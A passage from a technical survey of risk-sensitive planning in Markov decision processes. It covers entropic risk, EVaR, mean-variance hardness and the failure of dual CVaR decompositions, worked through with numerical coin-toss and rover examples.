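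In the first rover example with a battery of 7, s2 has a prize of 1.61 and a deadline of 2, while s1 has a prize of 0.69 and a deadline of 7. The costs of 10 exceed the battery, so they can be ignored. A rover that goes to s2 first arrives at time 2 and reaches s1 at time 4, so it collects both prizes, for a total of 2.30, which is −log 0.1. A rover that goes to s1 first reaches s2 at time 3, after its deadline.

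A known algorithm for Deadline-TSP always collects at least a fraction of the best possible prize, and this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/log n as the number of sites n grows. Hazon and colleagues prove that the same guarantee holds for the success probability, as long as the individual probabilities are not too small. The guarantee is weak in practice. If the fraction were one fifth and the best route succeeded with probability 0.9, their simplified bound would guarantee a success probability of only 0.18, and the sharper inequality in their proof would guarantee 0.37.

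Min-Budget is harder to approximate. Hazon and colleagues give a guarantee only for maps on which every site requires the same battery charge and has the same probability of success. The plan then only has to include enough sites to reach the target probability, which means nine sites if each has a 0.3 probability of success and the target is 0.95. An existing algorithm finds a network of roads that connects that many sites and takes little charge to drive, and the rover follows it. The resulting budget is at most slightly more than five times the minimum.

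In the other direction, they prove that no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of 1.003553 of the smallest budget, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm. Hazon and Gonen (2020), in *Probabilistic Physical Search on General Graphs*, raise the factor to just under 220/219, about 1.0046. A gap of half a percent would matter little, but no one has shown that a fast algorithm can guarantee even a factor of five on general maps. The result also means that the scheme of Aumann and colleagues, which comes as close to the smallest budget as the user likes in polynomial time, cannot extend to all graphs unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms.

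Results on road maps are much better than the guarantees. Hazon and colleagues took 40 pieces of the US highway network, with about 6,300 junctions each on average, and invented the item costs. Unlike the maps of Brown and colleagues, these have dead ends and missing links, so the best route may pass through the same junction twice. The most successful heuristic was branch and bound with repeat visits ruled out. It needed only slightly more budget than the optimum and ran faster than every other method except the greedy rule. A method modelled on ant trails needed 72% to 91% more budget than branch and bound. In the later experiments of Hazon and Gonen, ruling out repeat visits increased the budget needed by at most 20% on average.

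In the earlier experiments, even the simplest greedy rule for Max-Probability almost always came very close to the optimum, but in the later ones it did significantly worse than branch and bound. This may be because the later experiments drew the probabilities differently. A planner should probably test heuristics on maps that resemble the actual mission before trusting either result.

### When the ground is uncertain too

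All these experiments ran on computers, using random maps or maps of real roads, with invented item costs. They measure how well an algorithm solves the stated problem, but provide little evidence about whether the problem describes a real rover.

The assumption most likely to fail on rough ground is that the energy needed for each drive is known. In the first rover example, suppose soft sand means that driving from o to s2 uses 2.5 units instead of 2. The rover arrives with 4.5 units, but the drill needs 5, so it can only drive on and hope for the case at s1 that needs no energy. Its probability of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which eliminates the risk-aware route's entire advantage. The optimal route left no energy in reserve because Max-Probability does not reward keeping any. Brown and colleagues name uncertainty about the energy used in travel as a subject for later research.

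STEP, a planner that Fan and colleagues presented in 2021 for off-road and underground robots, uses CVaR to measure the risk of crossing terrain. Unlike a probability of success, CVaR distinguishes a slightly bad outcome, such as a wheel slipping on a slope, from a disastrous one, such as the rover overturning.

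## Exponential utility in Markov decision processes

Under most risk criteria, the best next action depends on the cost already incurred, just as a rover's next stop depends on its remaining charge. The exponential criterion is an exception, which largely explains its long popularity. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, gave one planning method for processes of fixed length and another for processes that never end. They maximised rewards. With costs, the planner minimises the entropic risk of the total cost Z,

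(1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]

For β > 0 this is the same as minimising E[exp(βZ)], because the logarithm preserves order.

### A coin toss and a gamble

Suppose a fair coin adds a cost of 0 or 10. The agent sees the result, then either accepts a certain cost of 3 or takes a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. The gamble costs 2 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it.

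At β = 0.1, the entropic risk of the gamble is 10 × log(0.8 + 0.2e), or about 2.95. This is less than 3, so the agent still gambles. At β = 0.2, the risk is 5 × log(0.8 + 0.2e²), or about 4.12, so the agent pays 3 instead. The choice switches at a β of about 0.104.

The coin never affects the choice. If it has already cost the agent C, and X is the cost still to come, then

E[exp(β(C + X))] = exp(βC) × E[exp(βX)]

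and the factor exp(βC) multiplies both options equally. At β = 0.1, paying scores 1.350 and gambling 1.344 when the coin cost nothing. When it cost 10, both scores are multiplied by e, to 3.67 and 3.65, and gambling is still better.

Other curves do not have this property. An agent that minimises the expected square of its total cost pays 3 if the coin cost is 0, because 3² = 9 is less than the gamble's expected square of 20. If the coin cost is 10, it gambles, because 13² = 169 is more than the gamble's expected square of 160.

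According to *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), a reader's summary of the 1972 paper, Howard and Matheson assumed from the start that adding the same amount to every outcome of a gamble adds that amount to its certain equivalent, the sure sum the agent considers just as good. Only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy this assumption. An agent's dislike of a small gamble depends on the ratio of the utility function's second derivative to its first at the current cost level. For the level not to matter, this ratio must be constant, which is true only of linear and exponential functions.

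*Risk Sensitive and Mean Variance Optimality in Markov Decision Processes* concludes that only these two kinds of utility function are appropriate for sequential decisions. That is too strong, since a planner can use others if it includes the cost so far in the state. An exponential utility function doesn't require this.

### The multiplicative Bellman equation

Let Wₜ(s) be the lowest achievable value of E[exp(β × cost from step t onwards)] for an agent in state s at step t. Costs are undiscounted, and the process ends after T steps.

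1. After the last step no cost remains, so W_T(s) = exp(0) = 1.
2. At an earlier step, the cost to come is c(s, a), the immediate cost of action a, plus everything after it. The exponential of this sum is the product exp(βc(s, a)) × exp(β × later cost).
3. The immediate cost is known once the agent has chosen a, so the first factor comes out of the expectation.
4. The later cost depends on the past only through the next state s′. Since the first factor is positive, it cannot change which continuation is best, and the best one has the value Wₜ₊₁(s′).

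The result is

Wₜ(s) = min over a of { exp(βc(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) Wₜ₊₁(s′) }

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The ordinary Bellman equation adds the immediate cost to the expected future cost, while this one multiplies. Writing V for (1/β) log W gives an equivalent form in units of cost:

Vₜ(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)) }

The course notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* combine exp(βc(s, a)) and the transition probabilities into a single matrix. The calculation then looks almost like ordinary dynamic programming and takes about as much work.

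In the coin example at β = 0.1, W after the toss is the smaller of 1.350 and 1.344. Before the toss it is (0.5 + 0.5e) × 1.344 = 2.498, so the entropic risk of the whole process is 10 × log 2.498, or 9.16.

For a process that never ends, Howard and Matheson look for the policy with the best long-run value per step. Under a fixed policy, each further step multiplies W by roughly λ, the largest eigenvalue of the combined matrix. The risk per step is (1/β) log λ. Policy iteration computes the risk per step and the relative value of each state, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats. An agent that takes the gamble above at every step has a λ of 1.344 and a risk of 2.95 per step.

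### Why so few measures are consistent

Entropic risk also has the same value whether the planner applies it once or at every step. In the earlier warning-light example with β = 0.1, the light comes on with probability 0.2. The expected exponential is 74.7 once the light is on and 0.8 + 0.2 × 74.7 = 15.7 at the start. The entropic risk is therefore 27.6, the same as in the single-step calculation, whereas nesting CVaR raised its value from 33.3 to 50.

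Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, entropic risk is the only risk measure that meets two requirements. The measure must depend only on the distribution of the total, not on when the uncertainty is resolved, and it must be computable step by step using only the current state and action. Entropic risk here includes its two limits, the mean (as β goes to 0) and the worst case (as β goes to infinity). Only these limits also satisfy the coherence axioms, so a designer who wants something between them must give up coherence, consistency or dependence on the total alone.

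### The difficulty of planning with variance

The link between entropic risk and variance at small β comes from the series for the exponential, which gives

E[exp(βZ)] ≈ 1 + βE[Z] + (β²/2) E[Z²]

Since log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, taking the logarithm, keeping terms up to β² and dividing by β leaves

E[Z] + (β/2) × (E[Z²] − E[Z]²)

which is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The gamble has mean 2 and variance 16, so at β = 0.1 the approximation is 2.8, where the true value is 2.95. Most of the difference comes from the next term, which measures how lopsided the distribution is.

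Replacing one criterion with the other changes the planning problem much more than one would expect from these numbers. The table gives the mean and variance of total cost for the four possible policies in the coin example, with variance weights of 0.05 (β = 0.1) and 0.1 (β = 0.2).

| If the coin cost 0 | If the coin cost 10 | Mean | Variance | Mean + 0.05 × variance | Mean + 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
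| Pay | Pay | 8 | 25 | 9.25 | 10.50 |
| Pay | Gamble | 7.5 | 28.25 | 8.91 | 10.33 |
| Gamble | Pay | 7.5 | 38.25 | 9.41 | 11.33 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 7 | 41 | 9.05 | 11.10 |

At both weights, the best policy is to pay 3 if the coin toss results in the low cost and gamble if it results in the high cost. Paying 3 after the low cost is attractive partly because it moves a low total closer to the average.

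Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an extreme example of this. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. If the variance of the total must be zero, the agent must choose 0 whenever it first received 1, so that the total is always 1. This is hard to defend as prudence, but it makes sense for a manufacturer who wants every component to be the same.

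They also prove that the planning problem is NP-hard, by encoding in it the puzzle of whether a given list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. In their decision process, half the runs end at once with a total of 0. The other half pass through one state per number, where the agent chooses to gain or lose that number. The variance is zero only if these gains and losses cancel out. For the list 3, 5 and 8, the agent can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8. A fast method for telling whether a zero-variance policy exists would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and none is known.

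Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers. Even with such rewards, the problem remains hard if the agent may base its actions only on the current state and time, not on its past rewards. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) described the field as having no efficient approach to the finite-horizon problem.

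### Choosing β

Exponential utility is convenient, but it can misrepresent preferences when stakes vary in size. Suppose a designer sets β by asking an owner which sure payment would be as bad as a 20% chance of losing 10, and the owner answers 3. The resulting β of 0.104 implies that the owner should be willing to pay about 85 to avoid a 20% chance of losing 100, which few owners would accept because the average loss is only 20. When β times the largest cost is large, entropic risk is roughly that cost minus (1/β) log(1/p), where p is its probability, so even a rare disaster counts almost in full.

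A formula from Grand-Clément, translated to costs, gives another interpretation of β. Entropic risk is the highest value, over all alternative probability distributions, of the expected cost minus a penalty. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For plan B from the machine example at β = 0.1, the worst alternative raises the probability of a breakdown from 0.1 to 0.94. The expected cost rises to 47.1 and the penalty is 19.6, which gives the same entropic risk as before, 27.6. A large β therefore represents little trust in the model. Trust may be easier to discuss than the curvature of a utility function, but this interpretation still doesn't determine which value of β to use.

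### Discounting and infinite values

With a discount factor γ below 1, a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Inside the exponential, this has the same effect as replacing β with βγᵗ, so the agent cares less and less about risk over time. If an agent with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 faces the same gamble every period, it pays 3 rather than gamble in the first seven periods. From the eighth onwards, its effective β is below 0.104 and it gambles. An agent that started in the eighth period would pay 3 instead.

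Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies under this criterion need not be stationary. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, he also proved that these policies eventually follow a fixed rule if the number of states is finite. The drift towards risk neutrality is reasonable if discounting reflects interest, because later losses are smaller in today's money, but it is harder to justify when the losses are injuries.

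One remedy is to apply entropic risk at every step with the same β and discount the result. The agent then pays 3 in every period, and some stationary policy is optimal. But the risk value depends on when uncertainty is resolved, because the static and nested forms agree only without discounting.

Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, keep the static criterion and compute values for β, βγ, βγ² and so on. They call positive β risk-seeking, but an agent that minimises E[exp(βZ)] with β > 0 is risk-averse. Their policies change over time only in the first N periods, where N grows logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. For costs of up to 10 per period, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, their formula gives N = 241 for an error of 0.1 in E[exp(βZ)], and each tenfold reduction in the error adds about 22 periods. This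 N can be much larger than necessary, since the optimal policy in the repeated gamble stops changing after seven periods.

Without discounting, the criterion can be infinite even when the expected cost is modest. Suppose a robot tries to free a stuck wheel, and each attempt costs 10 and fails half the time. The expected total cost is 20. The entropic risk is 30.9 at β = 0.05 and 38.8 at β = 0.06, but infinite at β = 0.07. Each further failure halves the probability but more than doubles exp(βZ) once β exceeds (log 2)/10, about 0.069, so the sum diverges. A planner with such a β would accept any finite cost for a tow, and could not rank two plans that both have infinite entropic risk. Discounting prevents this when costs are bounded, as does a limit on the number of attempts. A smaller β can also help, but the designer then has to choose β to keep the criterion finite rather than to match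 the owner's attitude to risk.

### From a tail probability to entropic value-at-risk

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, let the designer specify a tail fraction α and leave the choice of β to the planner. Their starting point is the Chernoff bound, which holds for every β > 0:

P(Z > z) ≤ exp(−βz) × E[exp(βZ)]

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for z gives a cost level that Z exceeds with probability at most α. The lowest such level over all β is the entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR:

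EVaR(Z) = min over β > 0 of { (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)] + (1/β) log(1/α) }

Strictly, this is an infimum, since the best β may be infinite. For a fixed β, the second term is the same for every policy, so the planner can minimize the sum by solving the multiplicative Bellman equation for that β. Instead of choosing β in advance, the planner can repeat this for other values and keep the policy and β with the lowest sum.

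For plan B at α = 0.15, the best β is about 0.096 and the EVaR is 46.5, compared with a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 33.3. EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same α, so it is a safe upper bound but can be very loose. Grand-Clément describes EVaR as the highest expected cost over all distributions whose divergence from the original is at most log(1/α). For plan B, the worst such distribution has a breakdown probability of 0.93.

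Unlike entropic risk, EVaR is coherent, and switching from euros to cents does not change the chosen policy because the best β rescales automatically. But EVaR lacks entropic risk's consistency over time. The agent can follow a policy computed with the β chosen at the start, but if it recalculates β halfway through, it may switch to a different policy.

### The number of samples needed for learning

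All of these methods assume known transition probabilities. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study an agent that must estimate them from a simulator, which it can query for any state and action. Their algorithm counts how often each next state occurs, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the nested, discounted form of the entropic problem.

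With S states, A actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted error of ε, the number of samples that suffices to learn the optimal values is, up to logarithmic factors,

SA × exp(2β/(1 − γ)) / (ε² (1 − γ)² β²)

They also prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least

SA × exp(β/(1 − γ)) / (ε² β²)

again up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding risk-neutral number is SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), with no exponential at all.

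At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the exponential in the lower bound is e¹⁰, about 22,000. Doubling β multiplies the lower bound by about 5,500, whereas halving α in the CVaR bound only quadruples it. The lower bound grows this fast because E[exp(βZ)] can depend heavily on events too rare to appear in a small sample. If a run can cost up to 100, a run with that cost and a probability of 1 in 22,000 adds about 1 to an average that may otherwise be close to 1. An agent that has never seen such a run cannot know whether to include it in the average.

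The two bounds are far apart, since the exponent in one is twice that in the other. Both formulas go to infinity as β approaches 0, even though the problem approaches the risk-neutral one, so neither bound is useful there. Both bounds describe the hardest problems of a given size, and an agent whose worst runs are only slightly worse than its typical ones may need far fewer samples.

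## Planning against the worst outcomes with conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst α share of runs, is easier to explain than entropic risk but much harder to plan with. An agent minimizing CVaR has to account for the costs it has already incurred, which an agent minimizing entropic risk can ignore. It can also later reject its own plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

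### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

The coin toss and gamble from the previous section show how this happens. A fair coin adds a cost of 0 or 10, and the agent then either pays 3 or takes a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Let α be 0.5.

Suppose the agent plans to pay 3 after a coin cost of 10. Half of all runs then cost 13, and no other run costs more than 10, so the CVaR is 13. If the agent plans to gamble instead, that half of the runs costs 20 with overall probability 0.1 and 10 with overall probability 0.4. The CVaR is then (0.1 × 20 + 0.4 × 10) / 0.5 = 12, so gambling is the better plan. The agent's choice after a coin cost of 0 doesn't affect either CVaR, because the total then never exceeds 10.

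Now the coin comes up 10, and the agent recalculates CVaR for the costs still to come. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes is the 20% that cost 10 and another 30% that cost 0, which average 4. Paying costs only 3, so the agent now prefers to pay.

Both calculations are correct. At the start, the worst half consists of all the runs with a coin cost of 10, so the agent averages over everything that can follow that cost, and the gamble's mean of 2 beats 3. After the toss, the agent considers only the worst half of the remaining outcomes. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, identifies this time inconsistency as the main drawback of static risk and the reason the best policy may depend on more than the current state.

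Ordinary dynamic programming cannot handle this. It chooses the last action first, assuming that this action will also be best when judged from the earlier stages, and here it would choose to pay.

An agent that recalculates at every step does worse than one that commits to a plan. The recalculating agent loses 3 whichever way the coin falls, for a mean loss of 8 and a CVaR of 13. An agent that commits to gambling in both cases has a mean loss of 7 and a CVaR of 12.

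### Adding the cost so far to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) made dynamic programming work for CVaR by adding the cost so far to the state. Their method uses the earlier formula for CVaR, the lowest value of w + (1/α) E[max(Z − w, 0)] over all w. To find the policy with the lowest CVaR, a planner must minimise over both policies and w, and it can do so in either order. It therefore fixes w, finds the policy with the lowest expected excess over w, and repeats this for other values of w.

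For a fixed w, the expected excess is an ordinary average. The past affects it only through the current state and the cost accumulated so far, so the agent doesn't need to track anything else.

At w = 10 in the coin example, an agent that has already paid 10 has an expected excess of 3 if it pays and 2 if it gambles, so it gambles. An agent that has paid 0 cannot exceed 10 either way. The expected excess from the start is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the formula gives 10 + 1/0.5 = 12. At w = 13, the agent that has paid 10 prefers to pay because its excess is then 0, and the formula gives 13. No value of w gives less than 12, so the planner keeps w = 10 and the corresponding policy.

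The agent must then keep w = 10 after the toss. Recalculating CVaR halfway through amounts to choosing a new w, which is why the agent in the previous example abandoned its plan.

The tail fraction α is used only in the last step, so the expected excesses of 1 and 0 also determine the choice for smaller α. Gambling after a coin cost of 10 scores 10 + 1/α and paying scores 13, so the agent should gamble if α is above one third and pay if it is below. A table of the lowest expected excess for every state and every remaining allowance (w minus the cost so far) is therefore enough to find the best choice for every α.

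The planner has to scan the whole range of w because the score can have more than one local minimum. At α = 0.4, the score is 12.5 at w = 10, rises to about 13.4 at w = 11.25 and falls to 13 at w = 13. A search that starts at a high w and only moves downhill stops at w = 13 and misses the better plan at w = 10.

The size of the table has been a bigger worry. Costs such as energy or money can take any value, so the planner must round them, and the total can become large over a long run. Many researchers therefore considered the method inefficient and looked for an extra variable with a fixed range.

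### Risk as a budget for an adversary

Chow and colleagues, in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, found such a variable by starting from a different formula for CVaR, its dual form:

CVaR(Z) = max over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here an imaginary adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ. It chooses these factors to maximize the expected cost, but no factor may exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. For plan B in the machine example, with α = 0.15, the largest allowed factor is 6.67. The adversary raises the probability of a breakdown from 0.1 to 0.667, and the expected cost becomes 33.3, the same as the CVaR calculated before.

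Chow and colleagues show that the CVaR of a policy's total cost equals the highest expected cost that an adversary can cause by multiplying the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any run is at most 1/α. The limit applies to the product because the probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the first transition by 1/α, it cannot increase the probability of the second.

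Under nested CVaR, the adversary gets a new budget at every step. In an example from Rigter, two successive fair coin tosses lead to four equally likely runs, and the two worst have costs of 4 and 2. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double probabilities. With one budget for the whole run, it doubles the chances of these two runs from 1/4 to 1/2, and the expected cost is 3. With a new budget at each toss, it doubles the chance of the bad side from 1/2 to 1 on each toss, so the run with a cost of 4 becomes certain and the nested CVaR is 4.

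This result connects risk with robustness, the ability of a policy to perform well when the model is wrong. A policy with a low CVaR also has a low expected cost under every model the adversary could produce within its budget. Chow and colleagues regard this as a second reason to minimise CVaR. It is a good reason, but the protection is limited.

The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so an outcome to which the model gives probability zero stays impossible. If a rover's map omits a cliff, CVaR does not protect the rover from it. The budget also limits the product of the factors over the whole run, to about 9.1 at α = 0.11. If the model understates the probability of every step of a bad run by a factor of 1.05, the budget runs out after 45 steps. CVaR is therefore better suited to a few large errors than to a small error that recurs throughout a long run.

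Grand-Clément adds that the adversary's changes must in general depend on the whole history, so the same state may have different transition probabilities on different visits. Such constraints link different states and times, which usually makes a robust planning problem hard. Under nested CVaR, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, and standard robust methods handle this case efficiently.

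In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) apply the dual form to complete runs, which avoids dividing the budget among steps. They train a diffusion model, which produces a whole run at once by gradually removing noise from random data. They steer it towards runs with low returns and train the agent on those. They report that in simulated control tasks, the resulting policies withstood changes in physical parameters better than those of existing methods. The steering weights grow exponentially as the return falls, which resembles entropic risk more than CVaR's sharp cut-off at the worst α share. They therefore discuss how to tune the weights to stay within CVaR's limits.

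### The risk level as a state variable

Chow and colleagues wanted a step-by-step calculation, so they kept track of how much of its budget the adversary has left. Their extra variable is a risk level y, which starts at α and always lies between 0 and 1. Let V(x, y) be the lowest CVaR that the agent can achieve from state x at tail fraction y. Their Bellman equation, which builds on a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, is

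V(x, y) = min over a of { C(x, a) + γ × max over ξ of Σ P(x′ | x, a) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′)) }

where C(x, a) is the immediate cost and γ the discount factor. The factors ξ(x′) lie between 0 and 1/y, and their average under the original probabilities is 1.

If the adversary doubles the probability of a next state, the risk level y at that state also doubles, so the remaining budget of 1/y halves. At y = 1 the adversary cannot change the probabilities, and the agent minimises the expected cost. As y falls towards 0, the budget grows without limit, and the agent plans for the worst case.

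In the coin example, the risk level starts at α = 0.5. The adversary doubles the probability of a coin cost of 10, from 0.5 to 1, and the risk level after that cost becomes 1. At that level the agent compares means, so it gambles because 2 is less than 3, for a total of 12. The choice at the second stage now matches the plan made at the start, because the agent no longer applies the original α at the second stage.

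When the coin flip gives a cost of 0, the same method makes the agent too cautious. The adversary has given this branch probability zero, so the risk level there is 0 and the agent plans for the worst case. It accepts a cost of 3 because the gamble could cost 10, even though gambling would leave the CVaR at 12 and lower the mean total cost from 7.5 to 7.

Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, identified this fault. In their example, with α = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of a bad state from 0.1 to 1. The agent then plans for the worst case in the other state, although it actually reaches that state in nine runs out of ten. They instead minimise the expected cost among all policies that have the lowest CVaR. The agent starts cautiously and takes bolder actions once no possible continuation could affect the CVaR. In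 four test domains, including road navigation with journey times from real traffic sensors, they report a lower expected cost than the 2015 method at the same CVaR.

A risk level can be any number between 0 and 1, so Chow and colleagues calculate V at a limited set of levels and interpolate linearly between the values of y × V(x, y), rather than those of V(x, y). For a cost with finitely many values, y times the CVaR at level y is made of straight segments. For the gamble in the coin example, it is 10y up to y = 0.2 and 2 above that, so interpolation is exact if 0.2 is one of the chosen levels. The curve also never bends upwards, so the adversary's choice at each step becomes a linear program that standard software solves quickly.

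The error shrinks as the levels get closer together, and the repeated updates converge at the rate γ. The interpolated value does not appear to be conservative, although Chow and colleagues call it that. Their own bound places it at or below the value it approximates, so it can underestimate the cost.

### A robot among misplaced obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a map of 64 × 53 cells with 80 obstacles, which leaves 3,312 states. A robot moves one cell at a time to a destination 48 rows away. With probability 0.05, a move goes to a random neighbouring cell instead. Each move adds a penalty of 1, and hitting an obstacle adds a penalty of 40 and ends the run. With γ set to 0.95 and 21 risk levels, the computation took about two hours.

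As α fell, the routes became slightly longer and collisions became rarer. To test the policies when the map was wrong, Chow and colleagues then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. They made 20 such maps and ran each policy 20 times per map, without replanning.

| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (α = 1) | more than 120 | 18.137 |
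| CVaR, α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

The difference in failures is far too large to be due to chance. But the cautious route probably uses more fuel than the table suggests. The robot needs at least 48 moves, so an average cost of about 18 must include discounting, which gives later moves less weight. At this distance, ten extra moves add only about 0.7 to the discounted cost. The cautious route may therefore be about a fifth longer, rather than 4%.

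The comparison also favours CVaR because the crash penalty is low. The total discounted fuel cost can never exceed 20, so a crash, at 40, is only about twice as bad as driving for ever. A planner that minimises the average cost would also keep further from obstacles if the penalty were 400. Chow and colleagues kept the penalty low because a larger one makes the computation harder, and they did not test whether raising it would have worked as well as CVaR. The experiment does show that planning with CVaR on one map can give a policy that tolerates moderate errors in that map.

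### Where the decomposition fails

The 2015 method can miss the best policy, however finely the planner divides the range of risk levels. Hau, Delage and colleagues proved this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). For eight years, most researchers had accepted that the method would find the best policy if the risk levels were close enough together. Hau and colleagues thank Yinlam Chow, the first author of the 2015 paper, for comments that inspired their work.

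The counterexample has a single decision. The original version uses rewards, and the method returns an optimum of 4 when the true optimum is 0. The version below converts the rewards to costs by reversing their signs and then adding 100. The problem starts with a fair coin flip. On tails, the cost is 90. On heads, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. As before, α is 0.5.

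If the agent accepts the certain cost, half of the runs cost 100 and half cost 90, so the true CVaR is 100. If it gambles, the total is 150 with probability 0.2, 90 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3. The worst half then averages (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.5 = 114. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 100.

In the 2015 method, the adversary chooses a new probability q for heads. Its budget lets it at most double the probability of either side, so q can be anything from 0 to 1. The risk level after heads is also q. The table shows the expected cost of each option under the adversary's probabilities. For example, at q = 0.4, the method values the gamble at the average cost of its worst 40% of outcomes. These all cost 150, so the expected cost is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 90 = 114.

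| Adversary's probability of heads, q | Certain cost of 100 | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Highest over all q | 100 | 114 | 96 |

To find the true optimum, the planner takes the highest value in each option's column, 100 and 114, and then picks the lower of the two. The Bellman equation reverses this order by letting the agent pick the better option for each q before the adversary chooses the q that is worst for the agent. The result is 96, a CVaR that no policy can achieve.

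The order matters because the adversary is only a way to calculate a policy's CVaR, and the policy has to be fixed before the calculation starts. In the Bellman equation, the agent can respond to q by gambling if q is high and taking the certain cost if q is low. In reality, the coin is fair, q is not an observable event, and the agent needs a single choice for heads.

The exchange lets the agent choose second, which can lower the reported cost but never raise it. Any interpolation error also makes the reported cost too low. A designer who relied on the reported figure could therefore approve a system whose actual CVaR exceeds the permitted limit.

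Hau and colleagues suspect that others missed the problem because the same decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, the only case that Pflug and Pichler had claimed. With a fixed policy the agent has no choice to make, so there is nothing to exchange. In the table, each option's own column gives its true CVaR. The equality between CVaR and the expected cost under a budgeted adversary also still holds, since it too concerns one policy at a time. The simulation results on the grid are still valid measurements of a particular policy, but they are not evidence that it was the best one.

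Value-at-risk (VaR) has a similar decomposition that does work for choosing a policy. Suppose α is 0.3 in the example with costs of 90, 100 and 150. The planner may divide the permitted 0.3 probability of exceeding a given cost level between heads and tails. The gamble exceeds 0 with probability 0.4, which uses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the allowance. Tails never exceeds 90, so it uses none of the allowance at that level. The VaR of gambling is therefore 90, compared with 100 for the certain cost. The decomposition works because the planner minimises over both the division and the action, and the order of two minimisations never affects the result, whereas the order of a minimisation and a maximisation can.

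Decomposition has been less successful for entropic value-at-risk, a coherent risk measure that Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, than for CVaR. Hau and colleagues show that the decomposition Ni and Lai published in 2022 gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues supply one that evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but it too fails when the planner uses it to choose a policy.

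### Why one policy cannot serve every risk level

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, Godbout and Durand (2025) looked for the cause of the failure, since a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, not when. They examined how policies that use the risk level are evaluated, and defined the CVaR evaluation gap as the difference between the value that the Bellman equation assigns to such a policy and the policy's true CVaR.

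In the heads-or-tails example, one policy accepts the certain cost at risk levels up to 0.6 and gambles above that. The adversary's best choice is to set q to 0.6, which gives the policy a value of 96. An agent following this policy accepts the certain cost on heads, so its true CVaR is 100 and the gap is 4. The adversary would have to set q to 1 to reach 100, but that would raise the risk level to 1, where the policy gambles instead of accepting the certain cost.

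If the policy instead breaks the tie at exactly 0.6 in favour of gambling, the method still reports 96, but the policy's true CVaR is 114. Tie-breaking can therefore worsen the CVaR by more than the gap between the reported value and the true optimum.

Godbout and Durand turn this into a general test. The worst case for a policy consists of one factor for each complete run, and the planner must be able to reproduce those factors by assigning risk levels along the runs. The factors at each step must average 1, and at each assigned level the policy must choose the action that the agent took. The evaluation is exact if and only if some assignment meets all these conditions. A policy that ignores the risk level always passes, because changing the level never changes its action, so the evaluation is exact for ordinary policies.

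They also examine a claim that made the 2015 method especially attractive, that a single calculation provides the best policy for every α. Their example, taken from Hau and colleagues, has one state with three actions. The second action is best there for α below 0.375, the third from 0.375 up to 0.6875, and the first from 0.6875 upwards. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the agent reaches that state with the same risk level, 0.5, but needs a different action each time. No fixed rule based only on the state and the risk level can be right in all three cases, whatever algorithm produced it.

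At α = 0.5, the 2015 method picks the second action in this example although the third is best, so the loss does not depend on how the planner breaks ties. Both counterexamples are tiny and were built to expose the fault, so they are weak evidence of how large the loss is likely to be on a problem like the obstacle map. In the first coin example, the method finds the correct CVaR of 12.

### Choosing a method now

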